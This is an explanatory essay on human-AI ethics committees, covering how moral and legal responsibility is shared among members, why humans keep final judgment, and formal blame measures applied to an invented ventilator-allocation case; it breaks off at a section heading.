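# Human-AI committees for ethical decisions: how responsibility is shared and why humans keep the final judgment

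## What a human-AI ethics committee is, and what responsibility means

A human-AI committee is a group of people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help them decide moral questions. The question might be whether a drug trial treats its volunteers fairly, or which patients should get a treatment that has run short. The AI system collects, sorts and analyses material. For example, it might search the medical literature, list the ways other hospitals have handled the same problem, or estimate how each option would turn out. The people weigh the values at stake, make the decision, and answer for it.

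Simon Kolstoe, a bioethicist at the University of Portsmouth who chairs a committee that reviews medical research, argued in 2024 that an AI system may become very good at assessing a case and recommending a course of action, but that adopting the course remains a human decision. He argued that this holds even if an institution orders its committee to do whatever the software recommends, because the order is itself a human decision about how to use the tool. That is true but doesn't help a committee much, since one such order could remove human judgment from hundreds of later meetings. The practical question is who makes the final judgment in each case, meaning the act that settles what will be done, as distinct from the advice and analysis before it.

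### Three roles for the AI

An AI system can have three roles in an ethical decision, each closer to the final judgment than the last. As a supplier, it provides facts, forecasts, summaries or lists of options. As an adviser, it also recommends one of the options. As a member, it has a vote that counts towards the result. *Artificial Moral Advisors*, a short philosophical paper, describes a similar progression of skills, from identifying moral dilemmas to presenting them to settling them. Identifying and presenting dilemmas is a supplier's work. Settling a dilemma is an adviser's work as long as people review the answer. If nobody reviews it, the AI system has in effect made the final judgment.

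Most proposals make the AI a supplier or an adviser. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications on AI in hospital ethics and found five tools under discussion, none with a vote. Four are suppliers: two would predict what an unconscious or confused patient would have wanted, one would predict whether a patient wants resuscitation in an emergency, and one would assess the risk of major surgery. The fifth, METHAD, is an adviser. It takes in the patient's condition and preferences and returns a number between zero (against the treatment) and one (in favour). Only METHAD had been built, as a proof of concept.

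Benzinger and colleagues ran their search in September 2022, just before chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a prompt) came into wide use, so their list of tools is out of date. Later writers have still mostly kept to the same limits. In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) would let AI support the review of research but insist on a human "final decider". In *AIMED*, Rivelli (2025) proposes that AI help draft the options and an all-human committee choose among them. An AI adviser also need not promote its own moral theory. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu imagine software that applies the user's own principles and values more consistently than the user would.

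A committee that asks an AI for figures rather than advice still lets the AI influence its decision. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, point out that a doctor who sees only a probability may be in nearly the same position as one who sees a recommendation. The number is hard to set aside if the doctor cannot check how the system reached it and the hospital bought the system because it calculates better than doctors do.

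An AI can take part in a committee's discussion without having a vote. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle (2025)* describes an experiment that compared human-only groups with groups that had an AI teammate. Each group discussed whether to program a self-driving car to put its passengers first, protect pedestrians, or treat all lives equally. An AI teammate that argues for one of these options is an adviser, even if it seems like a colleague. In research oversight, Hosseini and colleagues knew of no AI system that had served as a voting member. The nearest real example comes from business. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) an AI member of its board of directors "with voting rights".

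### The committees concerned

Three kinds of committee already make or prepare decisions of this sort, and they differ in how much power they hold.

A research ethics committee approves or rejects studies on people. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). The federal rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, published in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require at least five members. One must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and one must have no tie to the institution. The members may not all come from a single profession, and a member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in its review, except to provide information. Under the same rules, an IRB can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it, and approval takes a majority of the members present. Kolstoe reports that committees like his most often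 ask for more information and a few modifications rather than refuse a study outright.

Under these rules, an IRB may invite outside specialists to help with a difficult study, but they "may not vote with the IRB". The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) contains the same restriction in its parallel rules for research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Regulators wrote it for human experts, decades before LLMs, but it closely matches the role Hosseini and colleagues want for AI, which is to provide expert help without voting.

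A clinical ethics committee works inside a hospital and normally advises on morally hard decisions about patients, such as whether to continue treatment at the end of life. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*, a literature review, lists doctors, nurses, social workers, lawyers, clergy, psychologists, ethicists and community representatives among the usual members. The American Medical Association tells these committees to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers" and holds that nobody should have to accept their recommendations. Doctors can also choose not to consult a committee. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 German anaesthetists and internists for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. About 82 per cent had access to ethics counselling at their clinic, but only 59 per cent of those had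 ever used it.

A triage committee allocates treatment when there is not enough for everyone who needs it, as in a pandemic or after a disaster. Its members are typically senior doctors and nurses, often with an ethicist or an administrator, though some hospitals give the task to a single triage officer. A common reason for having a separate committee is to spare bedside doctors from choosing between their own patients. The committee may decide individual cases or write the rule that others apply.

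### An invented case: five members and too few ventilators

In an invented case, a hospital expects a severe influenza season and has fewer ventilators than it will need. Ethics committees often help with hospital policy as well as single cases, but here the hospital's management goes further and gives five committee members the power to choose the rule for allocating ventilators. The members are an intensive-care doctor, a nurse, a lawyer, a chaplain and a community representative who does not work for the hospital. A rule needs three votes to pass. An AI system has no vote but gives the members estimates of how likely different patients are to survive on a ventilator, and a written brief on the possible rules and the arguments about them.

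Suppose two ventilators are free and three patients need one. The AI system puts their chances of survival on a ventilator at 80, 60 and 30 per cent, and none of them will survive without one. A rule that favours the best chances gives the machines to the first two patients, and the expected number of survivors is

$$0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.$$

Under a lottery each patient has a two-in-three chance of a machine, and the expected number is

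$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3) \approx 1.13.$$

The lottery saves about 0.27 fewer lives on average each time, or roughly one fewer life in every four such emergencies, but it gives the sickest patient the same chance of a machine as the other two. Software can do this calculation for any group of patients, and faster than the committee can. Whether equal chances justify that loss is the moral question, which the calculation cannot settle.

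Members who agree on every figure may still vote for different rules. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied the closest real parallel, the allocation of donor kidneys. Their participants weighed the same facts about a patient differently and used rules of thumb to simplify the choice. Some changed their minds, and some had little confidence in their answers. They were both enthusiastic and worried about having AI assist. Based on these findings, Keswani and colleagues warn against using a simple model of people's moral judgments instead of asking them. The AI system therefore could not safely infer the five members' final judgment from their past opinions, even with a complete record of them.

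### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the committee adopts the rule that favours patients with the best chance of survival, and the AI system has underestimated survival for people with a certain lung disease. A woman with that disease gets no ventilator and dies. Responsibility for her death can mean at least four things.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the outcome. The faulty estimate, the votes for the rule and the influenza virus all contributed to it. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply blame, since even a virus can have it.

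A person is morally responsible for a decision or its outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. If the lawyer had noticed a warning in the brief that the estimates were unreliable for this disease and kept quiet to get home earlier, she would deserve blame. A colleague who cast the same vote after careful checking might deserve none, though both votes contributed equally to the death.

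Answerability means owing people the reasons for a decision when they ask. The woman's family may ask the committee why it chose this rule, and the members owe them an answer even if every one of them acted well. The AMA's guidance gives doctors a similar duty in everyday practice. They may depart from an ethics committee's recommendation, but they should then explain their reasoning. Opaque software makes this duty harder to meet, because people can report what the system recommended without being able to give the reasons for it. In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) object to AI-driven ethics advice because, they argue, staff who relied on it could not explain and justify treatment decisions to patients and fellow caregivers.

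Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay or can penalize them. The liable party is often not the one who deserves blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its staff's negligence, so if the intensive-care doctor had carelessly applied the rule, the hospital would usually pay the damages. Smith and colleagues add that a lawsuit can still hurt the doctor professionally and personally.

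People can feel more or less responsible than the facts warrant. A nurse may feel guilty about a death that nobody could have prevented, while a careless committee member may feel no responsibility for a bad decision because "the computer had the figures". One of the German physicians in the survey by Benzinger and colleagues feared that "the program will be presumed to be responsible" and that doctors will stop thinking for themselves. This was a single free-text remark, but 55 respondents raised overreliance on such tools as a risk.

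Smith and colleagues distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty that comes with a role, from retrospective responsibility, being held to account for what one did or failed to do. A doctor's duty of care is prospective because it exists before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing does. The five committee members also have prospective duties, such as reading the brief and asking how the system arrived at its estimates.

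The death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, is an example of retrospective responsibility. As Hosseini and colleagues recount, federal investigators found that an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks contributed to her death, and both the trial's investigator and the IRB received part of the blame. The case predates AI tools, but searching the literature is among the first tasks a committee would now consider giving them.

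Smith and colleagues adopt two necessary conditions for retrospective responsibility: the person acted voluntarily and could have done otherwise, and a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences. All five members in the ventilator case meet the first condition because they were free to vote as they liked. If the error lay deep inside a system that no member could inspect, a reasonable person might not have foreseen the death, and it is unclear whether any of the five is to blame. If the brief carried a warning about the estimates, the death would have been easier to foresee and the case for blaming the members would be stronger.

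The ventilator case raises two questions. The first is what happens to responsibility when five people and a machine all contribute to a decision. Each member might carry less of it, each might carry all of it, or some of it might fall on nobody. The second is what reasons there are for people to make the final decision when the machine may have better survival figures than any of them.

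## Whether to decide as a group: what sharing a decision does to regret and blame

The hospital's managers could have asked one person, probably the intensive-care doctor, to choose the rule for its ventilators. The usual reason to ask five people is that together they know more. The nurse knows how the ward runs at night, the lawyer knows which rules might break discrimination law, and the community representative may guess better than the others how patients will react to the rule.

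A less discussed reason to decide as a group is that if the rule leads to a death that people later regret, none of the five has to bear it alone. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, tested an idea they had developed with Ralph Hertwig, that this relief is a strong motive for deciding together. The three argue that sharing a decision reduces regret, punishment and stress. People regret a bad result most when they believe that the choice was theirs and that they could have chosen otherwise, and a group vote weakens that belief. A vote also makes it harder for outsiders to work out who did what, and it spreads any penalty over several people. Deciding together can also ease the strain when every option is painful, as when parents must decide whether to end a baby's life support. A group is then a compromise, because each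 member gives up some control but keeps a say.

Much of the early support for this thesis was indirect. Few studies had asked why people join groups, so the three psychologists drew on research about delegation, free-riding and the feeling of control. They had direct evidence that people feel less responsible when they act with others, but by their own account only circumstantial evidence that this protects people from regret, punishment and stress.

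### Experiments on regret

El Zein and Bahrami ran two online experiments, with 125 and 496 participants, in which each person played 48 rounds of a gambling game. In each round, participants first chose whether to play alone or with four others. They then chose between two lotteries, which could win or lose 50 or 200 points, with the majority deciding for the group. Participants saw both results, so they could regret a choice when the other lottery did better. For example, someone who lost 50 points when the other lottery won 200 ended up 250 points worse off than they might have been.

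After a bad result, participants playing alone tended to join a group, but those in a group also tended to leave it. The move into groups therefore proves little by itself, because people who lose may simply try something different. The size of the loss is better evidence. The worse the result for people playing alone, the more likely they were to join a group, whereas the size of the result had no detectable effect on whether people already in a group stayed. The effect was weak. The two experiments together gave a p value of 0.01 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect), but the smaller experiment did not show the effect on its own. About half the participants hardly ever switched.

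The experiments also measured what people took into account when they picked a lottery. One consideration was the expected value, or average payoff. If lottery 1 pays $x_1$ with probability $p$ and $y_1$ otherwise, its expected value is

$$EV_1 = p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,y_1.$$

The other was anticipated regret, which El Zein and Bahrami defined as the gap between the worst result of the chosen lottery and the best result of the other one:

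$$AR_1 = |y_1 - x_2|.$$

The option with the higher expected value can also be the one that risks more regret. Suppose lottery 1 has an 80 per cent chance of winning 50 points, lottery 2 has a 20 per cent chance of winning 200 points, and each loses 50 points otherwise. Lottery 1 is better on average, with an expected value of 30 points compared with 0 for lottery 2. But a person who picks lottery 1 could lose 50 points when lottery 2 would have won 200, a gap of 250. For a person who picks lottery 2, the largest such gap is only 100, so fear of regret would lead people to choose lottery 2 despite its lower expected value.

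Fear of regret and expected value both had less influence when people voted in a group. Less fear of regret might help a committee if that fear would otherwise push members towards a worse option. Less attention to expected value is a bad sign because it means people chose less carefully. El Zein and Bahrami suggest that some participants may have joined groups to save effort. A committee member might feel calm about the ventilator rule because they are thinking clearly, or because they have not studied the survival figures.

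Participants also paid less attention to expected value in the round after a bad result if they had decided alone. If they had voted with the majority, a bad result led to no such change, and if they had been outvoted, they paid more attention. Voting with the majority therefore protected participants from this effect, but El Zein and Bahrami worry that it did so because they reflected less on what went wrong.

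The members of these groups never talked to each other. The other votes came from people who had played earlier, and the stakes were a bonus of a dollar or a pound. The researchers didn't ask participants how responsible they felt, so the experiments can only suggest that feeling less responsible explains the results.

### How responsible people feel

In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) had forty people choose between gambles while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Participants chose alone, with one other person, or in a group of five that decided by majority vote. In some rounds, another player chose for them. In two-thirds of the rounds, they rated how responsible they felt for the result.

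Felt responsibility fell by 0.76 standard deviations between choosing alone and choosing in a pair, but by only another 0.24 between a pair and a group of five. The researchers scaled each person's ratings to the spread of that person's own answers. If committees work the same way, cutting the ventilator committee from five members to three would do little to make each member feel more responsible.

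The brain recordings followed a similar pattern. The response between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the result appeared was strongest when participants had chosen alone, and it weakened step by step as they shared the choice with more people. El Zein and colleagues interpret the weaker response as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. The recordings are some evidence that participants' ratings reflected more than modesty.

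The researchers also expected groups to help people claim credit for good results and shed blame for bad ones, but they found only the first effect. When the group of five had chosen the gamble that a participant voted for, a win raised that participant's rating by 0.23 standard deviations more than a win after choosing alone did. Participants disowned bad results more when they had chosen alone than when they had chosen in a group. But a bad result in this experiment only meant missing a small bonus, so there was little blame to shed, unlike when a patient dies after a vote on ventilators.

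Experiments in which people gamble for themselves also leave out the burden of choosing for others. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports two studies in which participants were slightly less happy when they made the choice than when a partner made it, whether the result was good or bad. If the partner did badly, participants were unhappier when they had chosen the lottery themselves. This fits the idea that being responsible for someone else is unpleasant, which gives people a reason to share the responsibility.

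### How outsiders divide the blame

Members of a committee might also expect outsiders to judge them less harshly. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues tested this in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (2022). They asked 1,002 people in the United States to read short stories and rate how much punishment a character deserved. In one story, Stacey realises that a climbing harness may be unsafe but straps her friend Kate into it anyway, and Kate falls to her death. Other participants read a version in which Stacey, Anita and James do this together.

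People recommended less punishment for a character who killed with others than for one who killed alone. Acting alone raised the odds of a harsher rating by nearly 80 per cent for intentional killings and by about 55 per cent for accidental ones. It made no difference for failed attempts at murder. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people see each member of a group as a smaller cause of the harm, but don't see the members' intentions as any less bad.

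The same explanation predicts no discount for offensive acts that harm nobody, such as desecrating a grave in secret, but the evidence for this is more mixed. In a second experiment, with 752 people, the discount did not differ significantly between harmful and victimless acts. The expected pattern appeared only when the researchers analysed just the first block of stories each person read. A further experiment, which tested 479 people on victimless acts only, found no discount, as predicted.

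El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2020), in *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, found that players in games about sharing points punished stingy groups as often as stingy individuals, although the researchers had expected more leniency toward groups. Participants offered a stranger slightly less when two other people's offers counted too. Punishing a group took points from three people instead of one, so the design may have hidden some leniency. Still, a committee shouldn't count on gentler treatment from the public, and it has even less reason to expect it from the law. Keshmirian and colleagues note that in many US states, everyone who takes part in a felony that leads to a death counts as a cause of the death.

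### Why feeling less responsible is not being less responsible

In both versions of the climbing story, Stacey noticed the fault and strapped Kate in. Anita and James also did wrong, but it's hard to see how their wrongdoing could excuse hers. People may recommend a lighter punishment for her because they divide the harm by the number of people who caused it, rather than judging what she knew and chose to do.

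People's feelings about their own responsibility can mislead them too. In the brain-recording experiment, the researchers fixed half the results as good and half as bad, whatever anyone chose. Participants didn't know this, and they felt more responsible after good results than after bad ones, even when they had chosen alone and their conduct was no different. If luck alone can change how responsible someone feels, the feeling is a poor measure of how responsible they are.

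Suppose the nurse on the ventilator committee skips the brief because she assumes the doctor will read it. She may feel less responsible for the rule than if she had chosen it alone. But she feels that way because she relied on a colleague without asking whether he had read the brief, and that feeling does not excuse her if she missed a warning that would have prevented a death.

A better argument for dividing responsibility is that when four members vote for a rule that needs only three votes, no single vote made the difference, so each member may be a smaller cause of what follows. How such votes should count depends on the committee's voting rule and its members' conduct, not on how the members feel. Even if each member's causal share shrinks, each still owes the dead woman's family a reason for the rule, and the presence of four other members isn't one.

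### The Seattle dialysis committee

The best-known committee of this kind chose patients for dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood when the kidneys have failed. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds and room for up to 12 patients, but 60 people needed a place, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*. Those without a place would probably die. The historian David Rothman recounts that Seattle's physicians asked the county medical society to appoint a committee of seven to choose the patients. Its members were a minister, a housewife, a lawyer, a banker, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon, and they stayed anonymous.

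This arrangement spared the doctors who treated kidney patients from having to choose among them. It also gave the committee members the protection of secrecy and of deciding as a group. *The Evolving Ethics of Dialysis in the United States* (Butler, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2016) describes the committee as an attempt to distribute the dialysis places fairly.

Seven people shared each decision, but this gave the members little protection, and some still found it distressing. John Darrah, a Lutheran pastor, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his immediate reaction to the invitation had been "No, thank you!", though he eventually joined. Proto (2020), a medical magazine, quotes the surgeon as saying that nobody could face these cases without "feeling a little sick inside". The small effects in the gambling experiments may therefore be a poor guide to choices between lives.

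Sharing the decision did not make the committee's reasoning sound, either. Proto also recounts how the labour leader compared two applicants' families. He argued that, for the children's sake, the committee should consider that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a young widow with six. Critics attacked the committee for judging people's social worth, and *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, calls the committee an unsatisfactory experiment.

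A single doctor would not necessarily have done better. According to the lecture, nobody knows exactly how the Royal Free Hospital in London chose its first long-term dialysis patients. The kidney specialist Stanley Shaldon later said that the people best suited to the treatment had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. These are also judgments of social worth. In Seattle, the committee members at least had to voice such judgments to each other, and a reporter, Shana Alexander, could observe the committee and write about it. Her 1962 LIFE article, which the online journal club NephJC reproduces, made the committee famous.

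A committee can share the burden of a decision without hiding its reasons. *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness* describes a dialysis programme in the Western Cape, South Africa, which also had too few places. Doctors, laypeople, lawyers, ethicists, patients and others wrote guidelines that sort applicants into three levels of priority. The provincial health department adopted the guidelines, and the public can see the method. The members still don't have to turn somebody down alone, and a rejected patient can find out why and appeal.

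### Triage committees and the bedside doctor

Many doctors have no committee to turn to. More than a third of the kidney specialists surveyed for *Bedside rationing and moral distress in nephrologists in sub-Saharan Africa* had to choose which patients received dialysis when there was not enough for everyone. In 2020, as Covid-19 threatened to exhaust the supply of ventilators, doctors and ethicists proposed that triage committees, rather than the doctors treating the patients, decide who received one.

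The proposals are based partly on a conflict between a doctor's roles. A doctor owes her own patient loyalty, and it's hard to be loyal to someone while weighing his claim against a stranger's. She may also have to comfort his family after deciding against him. A separate committee can compare all the patients, and one of its members can explain the decision to the family. The Seattle surgeon's remark suggests that the decision still causes distress, but the committee members who bear it don't have to care for the patient afterwards.

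A practical objection to deciding as a group is that it can be too slow. The Seattle members could take their time over applications, but *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out that doctors may have only hours, or in rare cases minutes, to allocate a ventilator. It suggests that digital technology could bring a committee together fast enough. In the invented hospital, the committee instead chooses a rule before the influenza season starts. The bedside doctor then applies the rule and can refer families to the committee for the reasons behind it. She remains responsible for applying it honestly and for reporting cases that it handles badly.

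### When a group is worth having

A group is the better choice when the decision is tragic, several kinds of knowledge bear on it, and there is time to discuss it. The ventilator rule meets all three conditions. A lone decision-maker would lack some of that knowledge and would bear sole responsibility for every death that followed. But if sharing the decision makes each member less careful, the committee can lose the advantage of having more people.

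A simple calculation gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose a doctor deciding alone would notice the faulty survival estimate nine times in ten, and so miss it 10 per cent of the time. If each of the five members notices it with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-c)^5.$$

With $c = 0.5$ this is about 3 per cent, so five fairly careless people do better than one careful person. With $c = 0.3$ it is about 17 per cent, so they do worse. They break even at about $c = 0.37$. A committee can therefore make up for a lot of individual carelessness, but only if its members check independently. If four of them rely on the doctor to check the figures, or all five read the same AI-written summary that leaves out the warning, the committee may be no safer than one person, though its members will probably feel safer.

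Silence is one sign that this is happening, especially from a member appointed for their knowledge. If the community representative has said nothing about the ventilator rule, the chair can ask her which rule she would choose if the decision were hers alone, and why. A member who can't answer has probably left the decision to the others.

A more serious sign is that nobody can give reasons for the decision. The doctor says the lawyer was satisfied, the lawyer says the doctor had checked the figures, and the chaplain says the AI system's brief seemed thorough. Each statement may be true even though nobody judged the rule. The chair should then postpone the vote until at least one member can defend the rule without citing someone else's opinion, and the others can say whether they accept that defence.

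Members' behaviour after the decision can also show whether they take responsibility for it. If they say "I argued for that rule" when it works and "the committee decided" when it fails, they are claiming credit for themselves and using the group to avoid blame. If a patient dies because of a faulty estimate and nobody on the committee asks to see the estimates again, the members have probably stopped treating the rule as their own.

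## How responsibility divides among the members of a committee

When several people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say which of them is responsible for a bad result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about governments, where many officials contribute to a policy. The usual responses are to blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejected both and argued for judging each official by what that person caused and chose.

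Suppose all five members of a committee vote for the rule that favours patients with the best chances of survival, and a woman with lung disease dies because the AI system underestimated her chances. A nurse on the committee can truthfully say that the rule would have passed without her vote, and so can each of the other members. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse worked for one person it would work for everybody, and nobody would be responsible for something they all did. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other actions that were sufficient by themselves. The rule needed three votes to pass, so if only two other members had voted for it, the nurse's vote would have been necessary. Her vote is therefore a cause.

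Thompson's second condition is close to the test that Smith and colleagues use. The person must not have acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and negligent ignorance is no excuse.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Even if all five members are responsible, it is unclear how responsible each of them is. Some people think responsibility is divided among those who share it, so that five people who did the same thing each have a fifth of it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* develops the similar but more careful idea that a person is partly responsible for an outcome if he or she partly caused it.

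Indiana University's *Who is responsible* argues against dividing responsibility by contribution. It starts from Shirley Jackson's story about a village that stones one of its members to death every year. If the village's 300 or so inhabitants split the blame for a killing equally, each bears 1/300 of it, which is almost none. Under this view, a murderer could reduce his guilt by recruiting helpers. If a million of them each dropped one grain of sand into the pit where his rival was trapped, nobody would be significantly to blame. The essay concludes that everyone who knowingly takes part is fully and equally responsible.

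The essay is right that adding people does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. Having two helpers did not excuse Stacey in the climbing story. The claim that everyone involved is equally responsible is harder to accept for a committee, because its members can differ a great deal in what they knew and how carefully they checked, whereas the villagers all know that they are killing someone. Some members can therefore be more responsible than others, even though responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided among them.

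Compensation has a fixed total because the victim's loss is a certain amount of money, but the law sometimes holds each wrongdoer liable for all of it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) explains that under joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the full sum from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of it from the others.

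### How close each vote came to changing the result

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how much each person's action mattered to an outcome. For a committee it depends on pivotal votes, meaning votes that would have changed the outcome had they gone the other way. A member who voted for the winning side has a degree of responsibility of

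$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other votes that must change before this member's vote becomes pivotal. A member who voted for the losing side has a degree of zero.

On the ventilator committee, a rule needs three votes to pass. If it passes 5–0, two other members would have to switch before the nurse's vote became pivotal, so her degree of responsibility is 1/3. At 4–1, one other supporter would have to switch, so each of the four supporters has a degree of 1/2. At 3–2, every supporter's vote is already pivotal, so each has a degree of 1, the same as a person deciding alone.

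These numbers are not shares, since they add up to 5/3 in a 5–0 vote, 2 in a 4–1 vote and 3 in a 3–2 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame (2014)* points out that the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, but doesn't behave like one.

Chockler and Halpern's measure takes a middle position in an old argument about voting. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) describes the standard economic account, in which only a pivotal vote affects who wins. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* argues that individual voters can be causally responsible even when no single vote changed the result. The measure gives such voters some responsibility, but less as the margin grows. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

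The degree of responsibility is a poor measure of what anyone deserves, though. The nurse could read the same brief, ask the same questions and vote the same way, and her degree would be 1/3 or 1 depending on how two of her colleagues voted. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

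They also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what a person believed before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, the chance that his rifle had the live bullets.

A committee member who doesn't know how the others will vote is in a similar position. Suppose the nurse votes for the rule and thinks each of her four colleagues is as likely to support it as to oppose it. The chance that the rule passes 3–2 is 6/16, that it passes 4–1 is 4/16, and that it passes 5–0 is 1/16. Her degree of blame for its passing is the average of her possible degrees of responsibility:

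$$\frac{6}{16}\cdot 1+\frac{4}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.52.$$

If she thinks each colleague is 90 per cent likely to support the rule, the figure falls to about 0.41. Believing that the rule would pass anyway therefore lowers her figure modestly, so a careless member could benefit from believing it.

Chockler and Halpern partly solve this problem by letting the calculation use what a person should have believed. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is zero when calculated from his own beliefs, but high when calculated from what he should have believed, if the danger is well documented and he should have checked. The second standard is the right one for a committee, because the first would let members reduce their blame by reading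 less.

### Dividing the group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern worried about cases where each member has little blame but the group is clearly at fault. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too. Each fisherman individually has almost no blame, because he believed he couldn't change the outcome.

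They judge the group first, asking how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, and reducing the blame if coordinating would have been burdensome. They then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation. In the calculation, members join a coalition one at a time. The coalition's blame is roughly how much it could have done to prevent the outcome, and each new member is assigned the amount they add to that blame. A member's final share is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining.

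If members lose nothing by changing their votes and can change only their own, a 4–1 ventilator vote gives each of the four supporters 1/4 of the blame and the lone opponent none. A coalition can block the rule once it includes two supporters, so the second supporter to join makes the difference. Each supporter is second in a quarter of the orders in which they could join.

| Vote | Degree of responsibility of each supporter | Total | Shapley share of each supporter | Total |
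|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Friedenberg and Halpern require that the members' shares of blame add up to the group's blame, a condition they call efficiency. They also require that members' names not affect their shares, and that members who add more to the blame of every possible coalition never get less blame. The Shapley value is the only method that meets all three conditions.

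Efficiency is the questionable condition because it requires the members' shares of blame to add up to the group's total blame. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject it. Cooper compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a particular part of it. And if each member can be fully responsible, the shares need not add up to any particular total.

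The Shapley calculation is still useful because it counts what members could have done to influence each other. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone thinks should pass. Five members vote no for private reasons, such as pleasing their constituents, and the bill fails. One of the five believed each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed each member who helped apply social pressure would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points, with only a small burden involved. The group's blame comes to about 0.390 and hers to about 0.073. If changing her own vote had been only a quarter as burdensome, her blame would rise to about 0.120.

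A member who had the same beliefs as the first but voted yes still gets about 0.022, because she could have pressed her colleagues to vote the right way too and didn't. The exact figure depends on invented costs and probabilities, so no committee should try to calculate its own. But unlike a count of votes, the model reflects that a member can be at fault for how she took part in the discussion as well as for how she voted.

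### When the mistake starts with the AI

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that these measures tend to blame whoever contributed most. They support this by citing a paper on using Shapley values to explain machine-learning models, which does little to show that the measures misjudge people. But the objection holds for committees. The intensive-care doctor may spend weeks testing the survival estimates and then persuade two colleagues to support the rule, while the chaplain votes for it without reading it. The chaplain deserves more blame, even though the doctor contributed more to the outcome.

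The three researchers propose to start with the decision to use the AI system. If it makes errors more likely than they would be with people alone, the decision is blameworthy to the degree

$$\delta=\max\{0,\;P(\text{error with AI})-P(\text{error without AI})\},$$

which they then reduce to allow for savings in cost. If the AI system makes errors less likely, the degree is zero.

Under one proposal, responsibility for a single error depends on whether people working alone would have made it too, and whether the system flagged the case for human review. If the system flagged the case and the human reviewer still got it wrong, the reviewer is responsible. If the system didn't flag it, the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible, even for errors that a person would also have made. The rationale is that a trustworthy system should request human help when it is uncertain,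 whether or not that help would have prevented the error.

In one test on chest X-rays, a neural network diagnosed pneumonia and a stronger network stood in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors classified, the first network had flagged only two for review. The stronger network would have made 83 of the remaining errors too, but would have avoided the other 73. The test used two programs, so the numbers may differ in a hospital, but it shows that many avoidable errors can go uncorrected when the first network doesn't flag them.

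The framework needs two changes before it fits the ventilator committee. It counts the AI among the responsible parties, a disputed idea that the next section discusses. It also assumes that people never see the cases the system leaves unflagged, but the committee sees the whole brief and votes on the rule. If the brief contains no warning about lung disease, the software's designers may well be at fault, but the members still had a duty to ask which groups of patients the estimates had been tested on.

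### A majority for each reason and a minority for the rule

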